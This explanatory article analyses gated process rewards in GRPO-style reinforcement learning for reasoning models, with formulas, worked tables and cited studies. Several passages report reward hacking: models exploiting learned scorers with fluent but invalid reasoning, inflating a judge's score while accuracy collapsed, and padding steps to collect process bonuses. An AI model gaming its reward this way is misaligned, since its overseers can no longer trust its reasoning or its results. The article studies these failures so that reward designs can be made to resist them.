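# What agents learn when process rewards are gated on successful outcomes

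## What it means to gate process rewards on success

When an AI model is trained to reason with a gated process reward, a scorer, often another AI model, rates the reasoning in each attempt at a problem. The rating adds to the model's reward only if the attempt ends in the correct result. Teams at Xiaohongshu, Zhejiang University, Baidu, ByteDance and New York University Shanghai published rewards of this kind in 2025 and 2026, for mathematics, programming and questions about images. Reasoning that ends in a wrong answer adds nothing to the reward, however impressive or sound it is, so it is not obvious how the training affects the model's reasoning on problems that it is going to get wrong.

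### How reinforcement trains a language model

In reinforcement learning, a language model learns from its own attempts rather than from worked examples. The model writes several answers to the same problem, usually with its reasoning before the final answer, and a program gives each attempt a number, called the reward. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make high-reward attempts more likely and low-reward attempts less likely. Researchers call this kind of rule a policy gradient, where "policy" means the model's way of choosing what to write next.

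A reward is only high or low compared with something. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, proposed comparing each attempt with the average of the group of attempts at the same problem. The method goes by the name of Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, and its core is one formula:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

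Here $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, $A_i$ is its advantage, $G$ is the number of attempts in the group, and std is the standard deviation of the rewards, which measures their spread. Suppose a model makes four attempts, and the one correct attempt earns 1 while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. In the basic version, every word of an attempt receives that attempt's advantage, so a bad step in a correct solution is reinforced as strongly as the step that solved the problem.

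If all the attempts in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. This happens often. In *PAPO*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on correctness alone, and the share of its attempts with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69% over the run.

GRPO spread widely after DeepSeek-AI (2025) used it in *DeepSeek-R1* to train a strong reasoning model, with 16 attempts per question. One researcher in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* thought almost all of the year's reinforcement learning on language models might have taken some inspiration from R1.

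### Outcome rewards, process scores and two ways to combine them

An outcome reward depends only on whether the final result is correct. A program can check this by comparing a number with the answer key or running code against test cases. Outcome-only training, which uses this reward and doesn't rate the reasoning, works well. The first version of R1 went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, with only a correctness check and an equally weighted reward for using the expected format. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that an outcome reward is also hard to cheat as long as the checker is trustworthy.

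A reward based only on the outcome scores a rigorous derivation and a guess the same if both reach the right answer. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, read AI-written programs by hand and found mismatches between reasoning and results in both directions. Some programs followed a good plan but failed over something minor, such as a missing import, and others followed a flawed plan but passed the tests by chance. An attempt with sound reasoning and a wrong result is a careful failure, and one with flawed reasoning and a correct result is a lucky success. The frequency of lucky successes depends on the task. According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), they are very rare in mathematics, where few wrong paths lead to the right number. In tasks where the model only picks the better of two texts, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed justification for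 a correct choice 26% of the time, and one smaller model did so 44% of the time.

A process score measures the quality of the reasoning, separately from whether the answer is right. Developers get it from three kinds of scorer.

- A fixed rule. Li, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *StructReward*, compare the intermediate result of each step with the results in a stored reference solution. The rule of Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepEyes*, is cruder: it checks whether the model used its tool for zooming into an image.
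- A judge model, meaning a general-purpose language model with instructions to grade. The judge of Tu, Li and Wen (2026), in *H2R*, marks a solution from 1 to 5. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE-RL*, have theirs label every step as useful, mechanical, redundant, a reversion or an error.
- A process reward model, which developers train for scoring and nothing else. Fan and colleagues had a language model write improved and deliberately damaged versions of the same reasoning, then trained a scorer to prefer the better version in each pair.

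The simplest way to use a process score is to add it. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) tests such an additive reward:

$$R = \lambda \cdot R_{\text{process}} + (1 - \lambda) \cdot R_{\text{outcome}}$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the reasoning counts, and the paper tests values of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. A later stage of *DeepSeek-R1* also added a term to the reward. The model kept mixing English and Chinese, so DeepSeek added the proportion of words in the right language, whether or not the answer was correct.

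A gated reward counts the process score only if the final result is correct. The table compares additive and gated rewards for an invented group of four attempts. The additive column uses $\lambda = 0.5$, and the gated column adds the process score to an outcome reward of 1 when the answer is correct. Advantages are in brackets.

| Attempt | Process score | Outcome-only | Additive | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
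| Careful success | 0.8 | 1 (+1.00) | 0.9 (+1.37) | 1.8 (+1.35) |
| Lucky success | 0.2 | 1 (+1.00) | 0.6 (+0.34) | 1.2 (+0.58) |
| Careful failure | 0.8 | 0 (−1.00) | 0.4 (−0.34) | 0 (−0.96) |
| Careless failure | 0.2 | 0 (−1.00) | 0.1 (−1.37) | 0 (−0.96) |

Under the additive reward the careful failure does much better than the careless one. With $\lambda = 0.9$ it would even beat the lucky success, by 0.72 to 0.28. Under the gated reward the two failures are indistinguishable, and training pushes both down equally hard. (A manager who graded staff this way would be showing what psychologists call outcome bias, rating a decision by a result that the decider could not have known.)

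### The gate in published formulas

Fan and colleagues write the gate as an explicit condition:

$$R = R_{\text{fmt}} + R_{\text{out}} + \mathbb{I}(R_{\text{out}} = 1) \cdot R_{\text{proc}}$$

$R_{\text{fmt}}$ is 1 if the response has the required layout. $R_{\text{out}}$ is 1 if the program passes all its tests. $R_{\text{proc}}$ is the process score, between 0 and 1. The gate $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A well-formatted response therefore receives a total reward between 2 and 3 if its program passes, and exactly 1 if its program fails, regardless of its process score.

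The reward of Tu and colleagues has two cases:

$$s = \begin{cases} \alpha + (1 - \alpha)\cdot\min\left(1, \dfrac{p}{\tau}\right) & \text{if } c = 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } c = 0 \end{cases}$$

Here $c$ records whether the answer is correct and $p$ is the judge's mark. The constant $\alpha = 0.6$ is the base reward for a correct answer, and $\tau = 4$ is the mark at which the bonus reaches its maximum, so marks of 4 and 5 both yield 1.0. The paper gives the range for correct answers as 0.6 to 1.0, but the lowest possible mark, 1, already yields 0.7. Most of the final questions require a proof rather than a number, so a judge model with a human-written reference solution also decides $c$, and the gate's reliability depends on that judge.

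Li and colleagues build the gate by multiplication:

$$R = 0.10\,R_{\text{fmt}} + 0.25\,R_{\text{right}} + 0.75\,R_{\text{right}}\,R_{\text{rule}}\,(1 + 0.15\,R_{\text{cons}})$$

$R_{\text{right}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a wrong answer makes the last term zero. $R_{\text{rule}}$ is the fraction of the model's steps whose results match the reference, and $R_{\text{cons}}$ is 1 if the last step agrees with the model's reported answer. A correct, well-formatted answer with no matching steps earns 0.35. If every step matches, it earns about 1.21, so most of the reward available to a successful attempt comes from its process score.

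The formula of Zheng and colleagues has the same shape as the one for programs, but the process score is a bonus for using a tool:

$$R = R_{\text{acc}} + R_{\text{format}} + \mathbb{I}(R_{\text{acc}} > 0) \cdot R_{\text{tool}}$$

The model receives $R_{\text{tool}}$ if it answers correctly ($R_{\text{acc}} > 0$) and has zoomed into the image at least once, regardless of what the zoom showed.

All four rewards give a lucky success some credit, but some other designs do not. Liu and colleagues reward a correct attempt with only its process score, so a correct solution with no useful steps earns zero. Shu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SAIL-RL*, multiply scores for the answer, the reasoning and the model's decision on whether the question needed long reasoning, and describe the product as a "logical AND gate". Tan and colleagues gate the advantage instead of the reward. They compute a correctness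 advantage over the whole group and a reasoning advantage over the correct attempts only, then add the two. These designs treat lucky successes differently, but none of them gives a failed attempt credit for careful reasoning.

### Why developers add the gate

The developers gate process rewards because they expect a model in training to exploit a learned scorer with fluent but invalid reasoning. DeepSeek kept neural reward models out of R1's training on reasoning tasks because it had seen this "reward hacking" in large training runs. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such model accepted 95% of correct steps but caught only 31% of wrong ones. In an example from *LogicGraph* (2026), judge models accepted a deduction that left out the rule it needed, apparently because they filled the gap themselves. The three judges tested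 in *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) gave high marks for completeness to reasoning with large parts missing. When Tan and colleagues trained a model on a judge's score alone, accuracy rose to 44.0% over the first 300 steps, but then the answers grew longer and longer, and accuracy eventually fell to 2.4% while the judge's score reached its maximum. An additive reward would be a milder test because it includes an outcome reward, but it can still give credit to wrong answers. Tu and colleagues found that without a gate, 34.2% of wrong answers got a process score of 3 or more out of 5. The gate stops wrong answers from benefiting from a scorer's mistakes, though correct answers still can.

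### Four predictions and a rival

Put the formulas together with the way GRPO compares attempts, and a hypothesis follows about what a model learns. It comes to four predictions.

1. Reasoning in successful attempts moves toward whatever the scorer rates highly. Correct attempts at the same problem differ in little except their process scores, so those scores decide which of them gain most. This works even on problems that the model always solves, where an outcome reward gives no signal. What the scorer rates highly need not be the best reasoning, however. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a valid solution by an unusual route can lose credit, because its intermediate results may not appear in the reference.

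2. Reasoning on problems that the model cannot solve gets no direct improvement, and it may drift. If all eight attempts at a problem fail, all eight earn zero (leaving aside any reward for format) and the problem contributes nothing to the update. Liu and colleagues concede that their gate gives little signal on hard problems until the model can reach correct answers reliably, and they put an earlier training stage in front of it that pays for solving easier sub-questions. Drift is possible because every update on a solvable problem changes weights that the model also uses on the unsolvable ones, and no reward checks the result there. Many versions of GRPO include a penalty for moving too far from an earlier copy of the model, which should slow this down. Shu and colleagues removed it.

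3. Admitting failure or abstaining becomes rarer. "I could not solve this" never matches the answer key, so it earns nothing, while a guess with one chance in twenty earns something on average. If another attempt in the group succeeds, the honest admission gets a negative advantage like any other wrong answer. The gate did not create this pressure, since outcome-only training has it too. But an additive reward at least leaves a way out, because a scorer could give marks for candour, and the gate closes it.

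4. Decorative steps spread where success does not depend on them. A decorative step looks like good process but has no effect on the answer. If a model can answer a question about an image at a glance, a pointless zoom still earns the bonus of Zheng and colleagues. They argue that tying the bonus to a correct answer discourages unnecessary actions, which seems right for attempts that fail and doubtful for attempts that would have succeeded anyway. Dong, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, object that a bonus for any tool call gives a model no guidance on when or how to use the tool. Their own first training stage pays for zooming into the right region, with no gate on answering the user's question. Written reasoning is open to the same abuse: *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes models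 that collect process rewards by piling up correct but irrelevant steps. A good scorer can push back. Li and colleagues divide by the number of steps, so padding lowers the score, and Liu and colleagues penalise redundant steps outright. The prediction is therefore strongest for scorers that only check whether a step is present.

The rival prediction is that better reasoning carries over from successful attempts to failed ones. The same weights produce both, and the model starts each attempt without being told whether it will succeed. If training makes the model define its variables and check its signs in successful solutions, it should also do so in failed ones.

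Related evidence suggests that gains from training can carry over to new problems. Tan and colleagues trained only on mathematics, but their 7-billion-weight model also beat ordinary GRPO on a programming test, scoring 63.9% against 61.6%. The model in *DeepSeekMath* practised on questions related to two mathematics datasets and improved on every benchmark it was tested on, including ones in Chinese. Tu and colleagues saw gains on outside benchmarks after training on just 105 problems. However, these results all count correct answers, so they cannot test the rival prediction, which concerns the quality of the reasoning when the answer is wrong.

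The two views are partly compatible, because the second prediction rules out direct improvement on unsolvable problems, while carry-over would be indirect. Whether carry-over happens probably depends largely on whether a model can tell early in an attempt that a problem is beyond it. If it can't, it has to reason the same way on every problem, so the habits it learned from successes should also show up in its failures. But a model that can tell could reason carefully where success is likely and carelessly elsewhere, and a gated reward would give it no incentive to be more careful on the problems it expects to fail.

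## Mathematical analysis of what a gated reward encourages and ignores

A gated reward's incentive for careful reasoning on a problem depends on how likely the model is to solve it. Let $q$ be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the average process scores of successful and failed attempts. A successful attempt earns 1 plus its process score times a bonus weight $b$. A failed attempt earns nothing under the gated reward and $b$ times its process score under the additive reward.

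### Expected rewards

A share $q$ of the attempts succeed, and these earn $1 + b\,m_1$ on average. Under the gate the rest earn zero, so the expected reward is

$$E[R_{\text{gated}}] = q\,(1 + b\,m_1)$$

Under the additive reward the failures earn something as well:

$$E[R_{\text{additive}}] = q + b\,\big(q\,m_1 + (1-q)\,m_0\big)$$

The first formula does not contain $m_0$, so if the reasoning in a model's failed attempts got worse while $q$ and $m_1$ stayed the same, the expected gated reward would not change.

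The incentive to improve process also shrinks as $q$ falls, so it is weakest on the hardest problems. Suppose that $b$ is 0.5 and some habit raises the process score of every attempt, successful or not, by 0.2. The additive reward rises by 0.1 on every problem. The gated reward rises by $0.1q$, which is 0.09 on a problem that the model solves nine times in ten and 0.005 on one that it solves once in twenty.

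The same fading makes the gate attractive to developers. On the problem that the model solves once in twenty attempts, the average process score is 0.5 in successes and failures alike. If the model could raise its score to 0.9 by writing text that scores well but never reaches the right answer, its expected additive reward would rise from 0.30 to 0.45, while its expected gated reward would fall from about 0.06 to zero.

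*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a small search agent that went wrong in roughly this way. Its reward was a plain sum of answer accuracy and several terms for good searching. By step 1,000 the training score had climbed to about 0.50, while accuracy on held-out questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. To fix this, Verma multiplied the search terms by a gate, arguing that the gradient toward them then vanishes when the answer is wrong. This is the same absence of $m_0$ as before, but here it is the purpose of the design.

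Verma's gate increases gradually with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 of how much the model's answer overlaps with the correct one. The gate is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 at an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer, so a partly correct answer gets partial credit for its process. The gate also multiplies the penalties for needless searches, repeated queries and malformed tool calls, so a completely wrong answer incurs none of them.

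A theorem in *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026) states that, under the paper's gated bonus, every correct attempt earns more than every incorrect one (apart from format penalties), and the bonus adds variation only among the correct attempts. This ordering alone is a weak reason to prefer a gate. An additive reward has the same ordering when scores are between 0 and 1 and $b$ is below 1, since failures earn at most $b$ and successes earn at least 1. Unlike the additive reward, the gate protects against the trade in the last example, where the model gives up a small chance of success for a higher score on every attempt.

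### A group of four attempts

GRPO, however, works with one group at a time. The table gives another invented group of four attempts, now with $b = 0.5$.

| Attempt | Process score | Gated reward | Gated advantage | Additive reward | Additive advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful success | 1.0 | 1.5 | +1.28 | 1.5 | +1.29 |
| Lucky success | 0.2 | 1.1 | +0.68 | 1.1 | +0.58 |
| Careful failure | 0.9 | 0 | −0.98 | 0.45 | −0.58 |
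| Careless failure | 0.1 | 0 | −0.98 | 0.05 | −1.29 |

Both failures again get the same advantage under the gate, as in outcome-only training. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) argues that outcome-only GRPO therefore misses the chance to reinforce partly correct reasoning.

Even the additive reward makes the careful failure less likely, though it reduces that failure's probability less than half as strongly as the careless one's. A careful failure becomes more likely only when its reward exceeds the group's average, which happens mostly in groups where few attempts succeed.

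### Groups with no success, one success or only successes

*VeriGate* calculates that a group of $G$ attempts, each with chance $q$ of success, gives no signal under a right-or-wrong reward with probability $q^G + (1-q)^G$. On hard problems, nearly all of this probability comes from the second term, which covers groups where every attempt fails. The gated reward gives no signal for those groups either. For a 7-billion-parameter model, *VeriGate* reports that 41.7% of the problems in the MATH dataset earned no reward before training, and 39.3% earned none after one pass through the data. On the harder DAPO-MATH, the share went from 79.2% to 77.5%. The paper adds that if training also penalizes the model for moving away from an earlier copy of itself, that penalty acts alone on such problems and can undo what the model has learned.

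A group with exactly one success is nearly as uninformative about process. Let the lone success earn $r$ and the other $G-1$ attempts earn zero. The mean is $r/G$ and the standard deviation is $r\sqrt{G-1}/G$, so the advantage of the success is

$$\frac{r - r/G}{r\sqrt{G-1}/G} = \sqrt{G-1}$$

The reward $r$ cancels out, so in a group of eight, a lone success gets an advantage of about 2.65 whether its reasoning scored 1.0 or 0.2. The gated process score can affect the advantages only if at least two attempts succeed. The next table shows how often that happens in groups of eight.

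| Chance of success per attempt | No success | One success | Two to seven | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92.3% | 7.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| 5% | 66.3% | 27.9% | 5.7% | 0.0% |
| 25% | 10.0% | 26.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 3.1% | 96.1% | 0.4% |
| 95% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 33.7% | 66.3% |

On a problem with a 5% chance of success, the process score affects fewer than 6% of groups. For small $q$ this share falls roughly with the square of $q$, so GRPO weakens the incentive on hard problems faster than the expected reward suggests. *GDPO* (2026) points out more generally that normalising a sum of rewards erases differences between reward combinations, and proposes normalising each reward separately before adding them. The process score would still make no difference in a group with only one success, because that success also has the group's only nonzero gated process score. Dr. GRPO,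 the variant Verma used for the search agent, does not divide by the standard deviation, so it gives a careful lone success a larger advantage than a careless one.

At the easy end the gate still ranks. If all the attempts succeed, attempt $i$ with process score $s_i$ earns $1 + b\,s_i$, and its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{s_i - \text{mean}(s)}{\text{std}(s)}$$

Here $b$ cancels. *VeriGate* proves more generally that adding a constant to all of its step-level scores, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves the normalised advantages unchanged. On problems the model always solves, the scorer therefore has as much influence with $b = 0.01$ as with $b = 1$, even if a developer chose the smaller value to limit that influence.

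The cancellation is also a drawback for the additive reward. When every attempt in a group fails, the additive rewards are $b\,s_i$, so the scorer's ranking has its full effect however small $b$ is. Scorers are probably least reliable on these problems. *VeriGate* compared a process reward model's scores with the correctness of the answers and found reasonable agreement on MATH-500, but much worse agreement on two harder sets, where many correct attempts received low scores. The gate removes both the signal and a good deal of noise from failed groups.

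### When care has a cost

So far care has been free. Suppose instead that careful reasoning costs $k = 0.1$ per attempt, for instance through a penalty on length, and raises the process score by 0.8 without changing the chance of success. With $b = 0.5$, care adds $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$ to the reward of any attempt whose process score counts. Under the gate it pays if

$$0.4\,q > 0.1, \quad \text{that is,} \quad q > 0.25$$

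Under the additive reward, being careful is always worthwhile, because 0.4 is more than 0.1. The gated reward encourages the model to be careful on problems it solves more than a quarter of the time and careless on the rest.

The threshold moves if care also helps the model succeed. Suppose care raises the chance of success by $\delta$ and the process score of successes from 0.2 to 1.0. The expected gated reward then rises by $1.5\delta + 0.4q$. On a problem with $q = 0.05$, the gated reward favours care once $\delta$ exceeds about 0.053, so care would have to roughly double the chance of success. Under an outcome-only reward, $\delta$ would have to exceed 0.1. Within this example, the gated reward therefore favours care more than a pure outcome reward does, even on a hard problem, but less than the additive reward does.

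If the length penalty is inside the gate, it applies only to successful attempts, and the net gain from care becomes $q(0.4 - 0.1)$, which is positive for every $q$ above zero. The process score of Liu and colleagues works this way, rewarding conciseness only in correct answers. They did this to avoid rewarding short wrong answers, but it also removes the threshold. The incentive to be careful still shrinks as $q$ falls.

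The threshold also matters only if the model can tell which problems are hard. Suppose half of the training problems have $q = 0.75$ and half have $q = 0.05$, with the cost outside the gate. Taking care gains 0.20 per attempt on the easy half and loses 0.08 on the hard half. Averaged over all attempts, taking care on every problem gains 0.06, and taking care only on the easy half gains 0.10. Telling the halves apart is worth only 0.04 per attempt, which may be too weak an incentive to shape behaviour much.

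### What failed attempts contribute to the update

It would be easy to conclude that failed attempts teach the model nothing, or that they teach it to avoid careful reasoning. Neither is right in general. Write $\pi(y)$ for the probability that the model produces attempt $y$, and $\nabla$ for the gradient with respect to the model's weights. A policy gradient multiplies each attempt's advantage by $\nabla\log\pi(y)$, the direction that makes the attempt more likely. Since $\pi(y)\nabla\log\pi(y) = \nabla\pi(y)$, summing over all the failures gives

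$$\sum_{y\ \text{fails}} \pi(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y) = \nabla(1-q) = -\nabla q$$

The sum is not zero. It points toward a lower chance of success, as one would expect of a push toward failures. But failures have negative advantages. If $B$ is the average reward and each failure counts as $-B$, the failures together contribute $+B\,\nabla q$, which is a push toward success. (Training on a filtered record of successes lacks this part of the update, because it never shows the model a failure.)

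For example, a model might use method X in 50 of 100 attempts and method Y in the other 50. If X succeeds 60% of the time and Y 20%, X fails 20 times and Y fails 40 times. Penalizing every failure equally then penalizes Y twice as often as X, so the model shifts toward X even though the penalty doesn't depend on the method.

We now replace the methods with careful and careless reasoning, and assume that care makes no difference to success. Each careful failure gets a penalty, as the four-attempt table shows. But half of the failures are careful and half careless, so equal penalties don't change the balance between them, and the update doesn't penalize carefulness itself. However, the gated update has no term that would improve reasoning in failures for its own sake. The additive reward equals the gated reward plus such a term, $b(1-q)\,m_0$.

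### The objection from causal credit

This leads to the strongest objection to the idea that gated rewards spoil reasoning in failures. On average, a policy gradient credits a step for the difference that the step makes to the expected reward, and not for the company it keeps. Let $h$ be the text so far and $a$ the next step. The credit is

$$A(h, a) = Q(h, a) - V(h)$$

where $Q(h,a)$ is the expected reward if the model writes $a$ next, and $V(h)$ is the expected reward averaged over all the steps that it might write. This is an advantage for a single step. If $a$ leaves the chance of success as it was, its outcome credit is zero. It may turn up in many successes, but given the same text so far it turns up just as often in failures, and the pushes cancel.

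Two of the earlier predictions now look weaker. The first was that reasoning on problems beyond the model's reach gets no direct improvement. This is true at $q = 0$, but a careful step that raises the chance of success from 2% to 3% gets positive credit under any reward that depends on the outcome, whether or not the process score reflects it. The second was that decorative steps would spread. Outcome-only training gives these steps no credit on average. If a decorative step raises the process score by $\Delta$, it adds $b\,q_h\,\Delta$ to the expected reward under the gate, where $q_h$ is the chance of success given the text so far, and $b\,\Delta$ under the additive reward. The gate therefore never increases the expected gain from decoration relative to the additive reward, and reduces it wherever failure is possible. The problem comes from a scorer that rewards useless steps, and the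 gate confines it to problems the model can solve.

The step-level advantage would make a good process score. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that maximising the summed advantages of any fixed policy yields the same best policy as maximising the original reward. Their proof uses the performance difference lemma, an older result showing that the total advantage a new policy collects equals its improvement over the old one. They also show that using $Q$ alone can lead to a worse policy. A score built from advantages would give a decorative step zero, but judge models that rate how good a step looks do not compute advantages.

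### A theorem that outcome rewards favour sound reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turn the objection into a theorem about whole attempts. They sort attempts by whether the reasoning is sound, meaning accurate and complete. Let $p_c$ be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, $\alpha$ the chance that such an attempt gets the right answer and $\beta$ the chance that an unsound one does. The theorem has two assumptions:

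- Sound reasoning is more likely than unsound reasoning to give a right answer, so $\alpha > \beta$.
- The group is large enough for stable averages, and contains both right and wrong answers.

The average reward is then $p_c\alpha + (1-p_c)\beta$. Subtracting it from $\alpha$ and from $\beta$, and dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma$, gives the expected advantages in a large group:

$$\text{sound: } \frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} > 0 \qquad \text{unsound: } \frac{-p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} < 0$$

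If half of the attempts are sound, and sound attempts succeed 60% of the time against 20% for the others, the average advantage is +0.41 for sound attempts and −0.41 for the others. The average for sound attempts is positive even though it includes the ones that fail, which have negative advantages.

Wen and colleagues conclude that the share of sound reasoning rises steadily during training. This step is less rigorous than the rest of the argument, because an update to a real network changes the probabilities of many attempts at once, and a positive average advantage does not guarantee that sound reasoning becomes more common with every update. The second assumption is also weakest on hard problems. If half of the attempts use sound reasoning, and success rates are 3% for sound and 1% for unsound reasoning, the expected advantage of sound reasoning shrinks to 0.07 even though it is three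 times as likely to succeed. About 85% of groups of eight attempts would contain no success.

The first assumption can fail, as the paper acknowledges. A model may have picked up a bias in earlier training that is wrong but happens to give right answers, and outcome rewards would then reinforce it. The proof uses only the link between soundness and success, so the theorem applies to any feature of an attempt that is linked to success in the same way. Wen and colleagues replace "sound" with "long" to explain why answers grow longer during training.

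A gated score can correct a bad shortcut only up to a point. Suppose the shortcut succeeds 30% of the time and sound reasoning 20%, and the scorer correctly gives them 0.2 and 1.0. With $b = 0.5$, the expected gated rewards are $0.3 \times 1.1 = 0.33$ for the shortcut and $0.2 \times 1.5 = 0.30$ for sound reasoning, so the shortcut still earns more. The additive reward gives 0.40 for the shortcut and 0.70 for sound reasoning. Because the gated score multiplies the chance of success, with these scores and this weight sound reasoning earns more only if the shortcut is less than about 1.36 times as likely to succeed. Raising $b$ to 1 would be enough to make sound reasoning earn more in this example.

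### Whether outcomes carry enough information

Credit that points in the right direction on average is of little use if the learner needs a million attempts to detect it. Learning theorists have studied how much harder learning becomes when feedback covers only the whole attempt. In an early positive result, *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2021) gives an efficient algorithm that learns from a single good-or-bad label per attempt, provided the labels follow a parametric model.

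Jia and colleagues went further in the case where an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded attempts. Their learner receives only each attempt's total reward. It fits a model of single-step rewards so that their sums match the recorded totals, then trains on the fitted rewards as if someone had supplied them. The error grows only polynomially with the number of steps, so outcome feedback is not fundamentally harder to learn from than process feedback. This works because many attempts pass through the same intermediate state and then diverge. A model that misjudged the rewards leading up to that state could not match the totals of all the attempts that pass through it.

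The result requires the recorded attempts to cover the states and steps that matter. Language models fit this requirement poorly because the state is the entire text so far, so two long attempts rarely share a state. In discussing a related training method, Jia and colleagues note that when each step is a single word, their coverage measure becomes the far more demanding measure over whole attempts.

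Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, analyze how much more data a learner needs when it sees only the outcome of each attempt instead of the reward for each step. When the total is a sum of step rewards, the number of attempts needed is multiplied by the number of steps, so a 20-step task needs on the order of 20 times as many. When an attempt counts as a success only if *every* step is right, the number of attempts needed can grow exponentially with the number of steps. By their bound, a learner with 20 steps may need more than 260,000 recorded attempts to get within one eighth of the best possible success rate. The problem is like opening a lock with 20 two-way switches that must all be set correctly. Someone who learns only whether the lock opened has to try combinations, but could set the switches one at a time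 if told which were right.

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) found a similar split for learners that gather their own attempts. Its algorithm learns efficiently from outcomes under a coverage condition, but the paper also constructs a two-step problem where learning from outcome feedback takes exponentially more attempts than learning from step-by-step feedback.

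A long proof or program is more like the lock than the sum. An attempt with 19 of 20 steps right fails, and under a gated reward it earns the same as an attempt with 10 right. Process scores on failed attempts could show which steps were right, but the gate discards them. However, the theorems assume that the step feedback is truthful, so they give the most an agent could learn from failures, not what it would learn from a fallible judge's scores.

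### What the averages leave out

The causal objection holds on average, for an idealised update. An actual training run can differ from that average for several reasons, the first of which is the scorer. A decorative step earns a bonus whenever the scorer rates it highly and the attempt succeeds. On problems that the model always solves, $b$ cancels, so the bonus has its full effect. Using more attempts would not remove the bonus, because it is part of the expected reward.

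Chance also affects which habits the update reinforces. Take a group with four successes and four failures, and a harmless phrase that appears in each attempt with probability one half. The phrase appears equally often in successes and failures in only 27% of such groups. In the other 73%, the update makes the phrase more or less likely by chance alone. These changes average out to zero, but they can still add up to a large shift in a habit, much as a neutral gene can spread through a small population. A related problem affects rare solutions. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) compared the probabilities of correct solutions before and after GRPO training, and found that the least likely ones in each group almost never became more likely. These would include careful but unusual solutions to hard problems.

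Crediting whole attempts makes the noise worse. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that GRPO is poorly suited to learning which step in a chain matters, because it reinforces each successful sequence as a unit. This is consistent with the objection, since a noisy estimate can still be right on average, but the cancellation may take more attempts than a training run provides. *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting* (2025) shows that a lucky success also distorts the advantages of the other attempts in its group. In a group of eight with one sound success and one lucky one, the sound success gets an advantage of 1.73. It would get 2.65 if the lucky attempt counted as a failure. The six real failures get −0.58 instead of −0.38, so any careful attempts among them are penalized more because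 another attempt was lucky.

Common versions of GRPO also divide each attempt's update by its length, which breaks the cancellation. With an advantage of −0.98, each word of a 100-word failure gets a penalty ten times as large as each word of a 1,000-word failure. Verma noticed this effect in the search agent, where the penalty was weaker for long wrong answers. The effect gives a model a small incentive to make its failed attempts longer, with or without a gate.

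Finally, the step-by-step argument assumes that the model can adjust its behaviour in each situation separately, but every situation shares the same weights. In *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model with rewards for correctness and format only. For each attempt that reached the right answer, they located the first sentence at which a program could extract and confirm that answer. During training, words associated with checking became more common both before that point, where checking may help, and after it, where most checking is probably useless. For the same problem, successful attempts also repeated their answer more often than failed ones. Wei and colleagues blame whole-attempt credit, though they caution that it doesn't necessarily reinforce every later word.

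By the causal argument, checking that cannot change the outcome should gain nothing on average, and dividing by length should favour stopping early in a success. Such checking still grew, probably because the model learned to check where checking helped and, since the weights are shared, kept checking where it didn't help. The same spillover could carry careful habits from successful attempts into failed ones, but the algebra does not show how strong this effect is.

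## Statistical evidence on learning from a record of successes

A policy gradient uses both failed and successful attempts, but some other ways of learning use only the successes, as when a model imitates its own correct solutions or a manager studies thriving companies. A record of successes can mislead even if every entry is accurate, and collecting more successes does not help.

### How selection creates a false association

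Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at one problem. It recalls a useful theorem in half of them and, independently, reasons carefully in half. Either is enough to reach the right answer.

| | Attempts | Careful attempts | Successes | Careful successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem recalled | 50 | 25 (50%) | 50 | 25 (50%) |
| Theorem not recalled | 50 | 25 (50%) | 25 | 25 (100%) |

Among the successes, attempts that used the theorem look more careless than those that didn't, because careless attempts without the theorem all failed and are missing from the record. Using the theorem did not cause the carelessness. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox, after Joseph Berkson, who described it among hospital patients in 1946. It is also called collider bias, because the arrows from the two causes collide at the outcome in a causal diagram.

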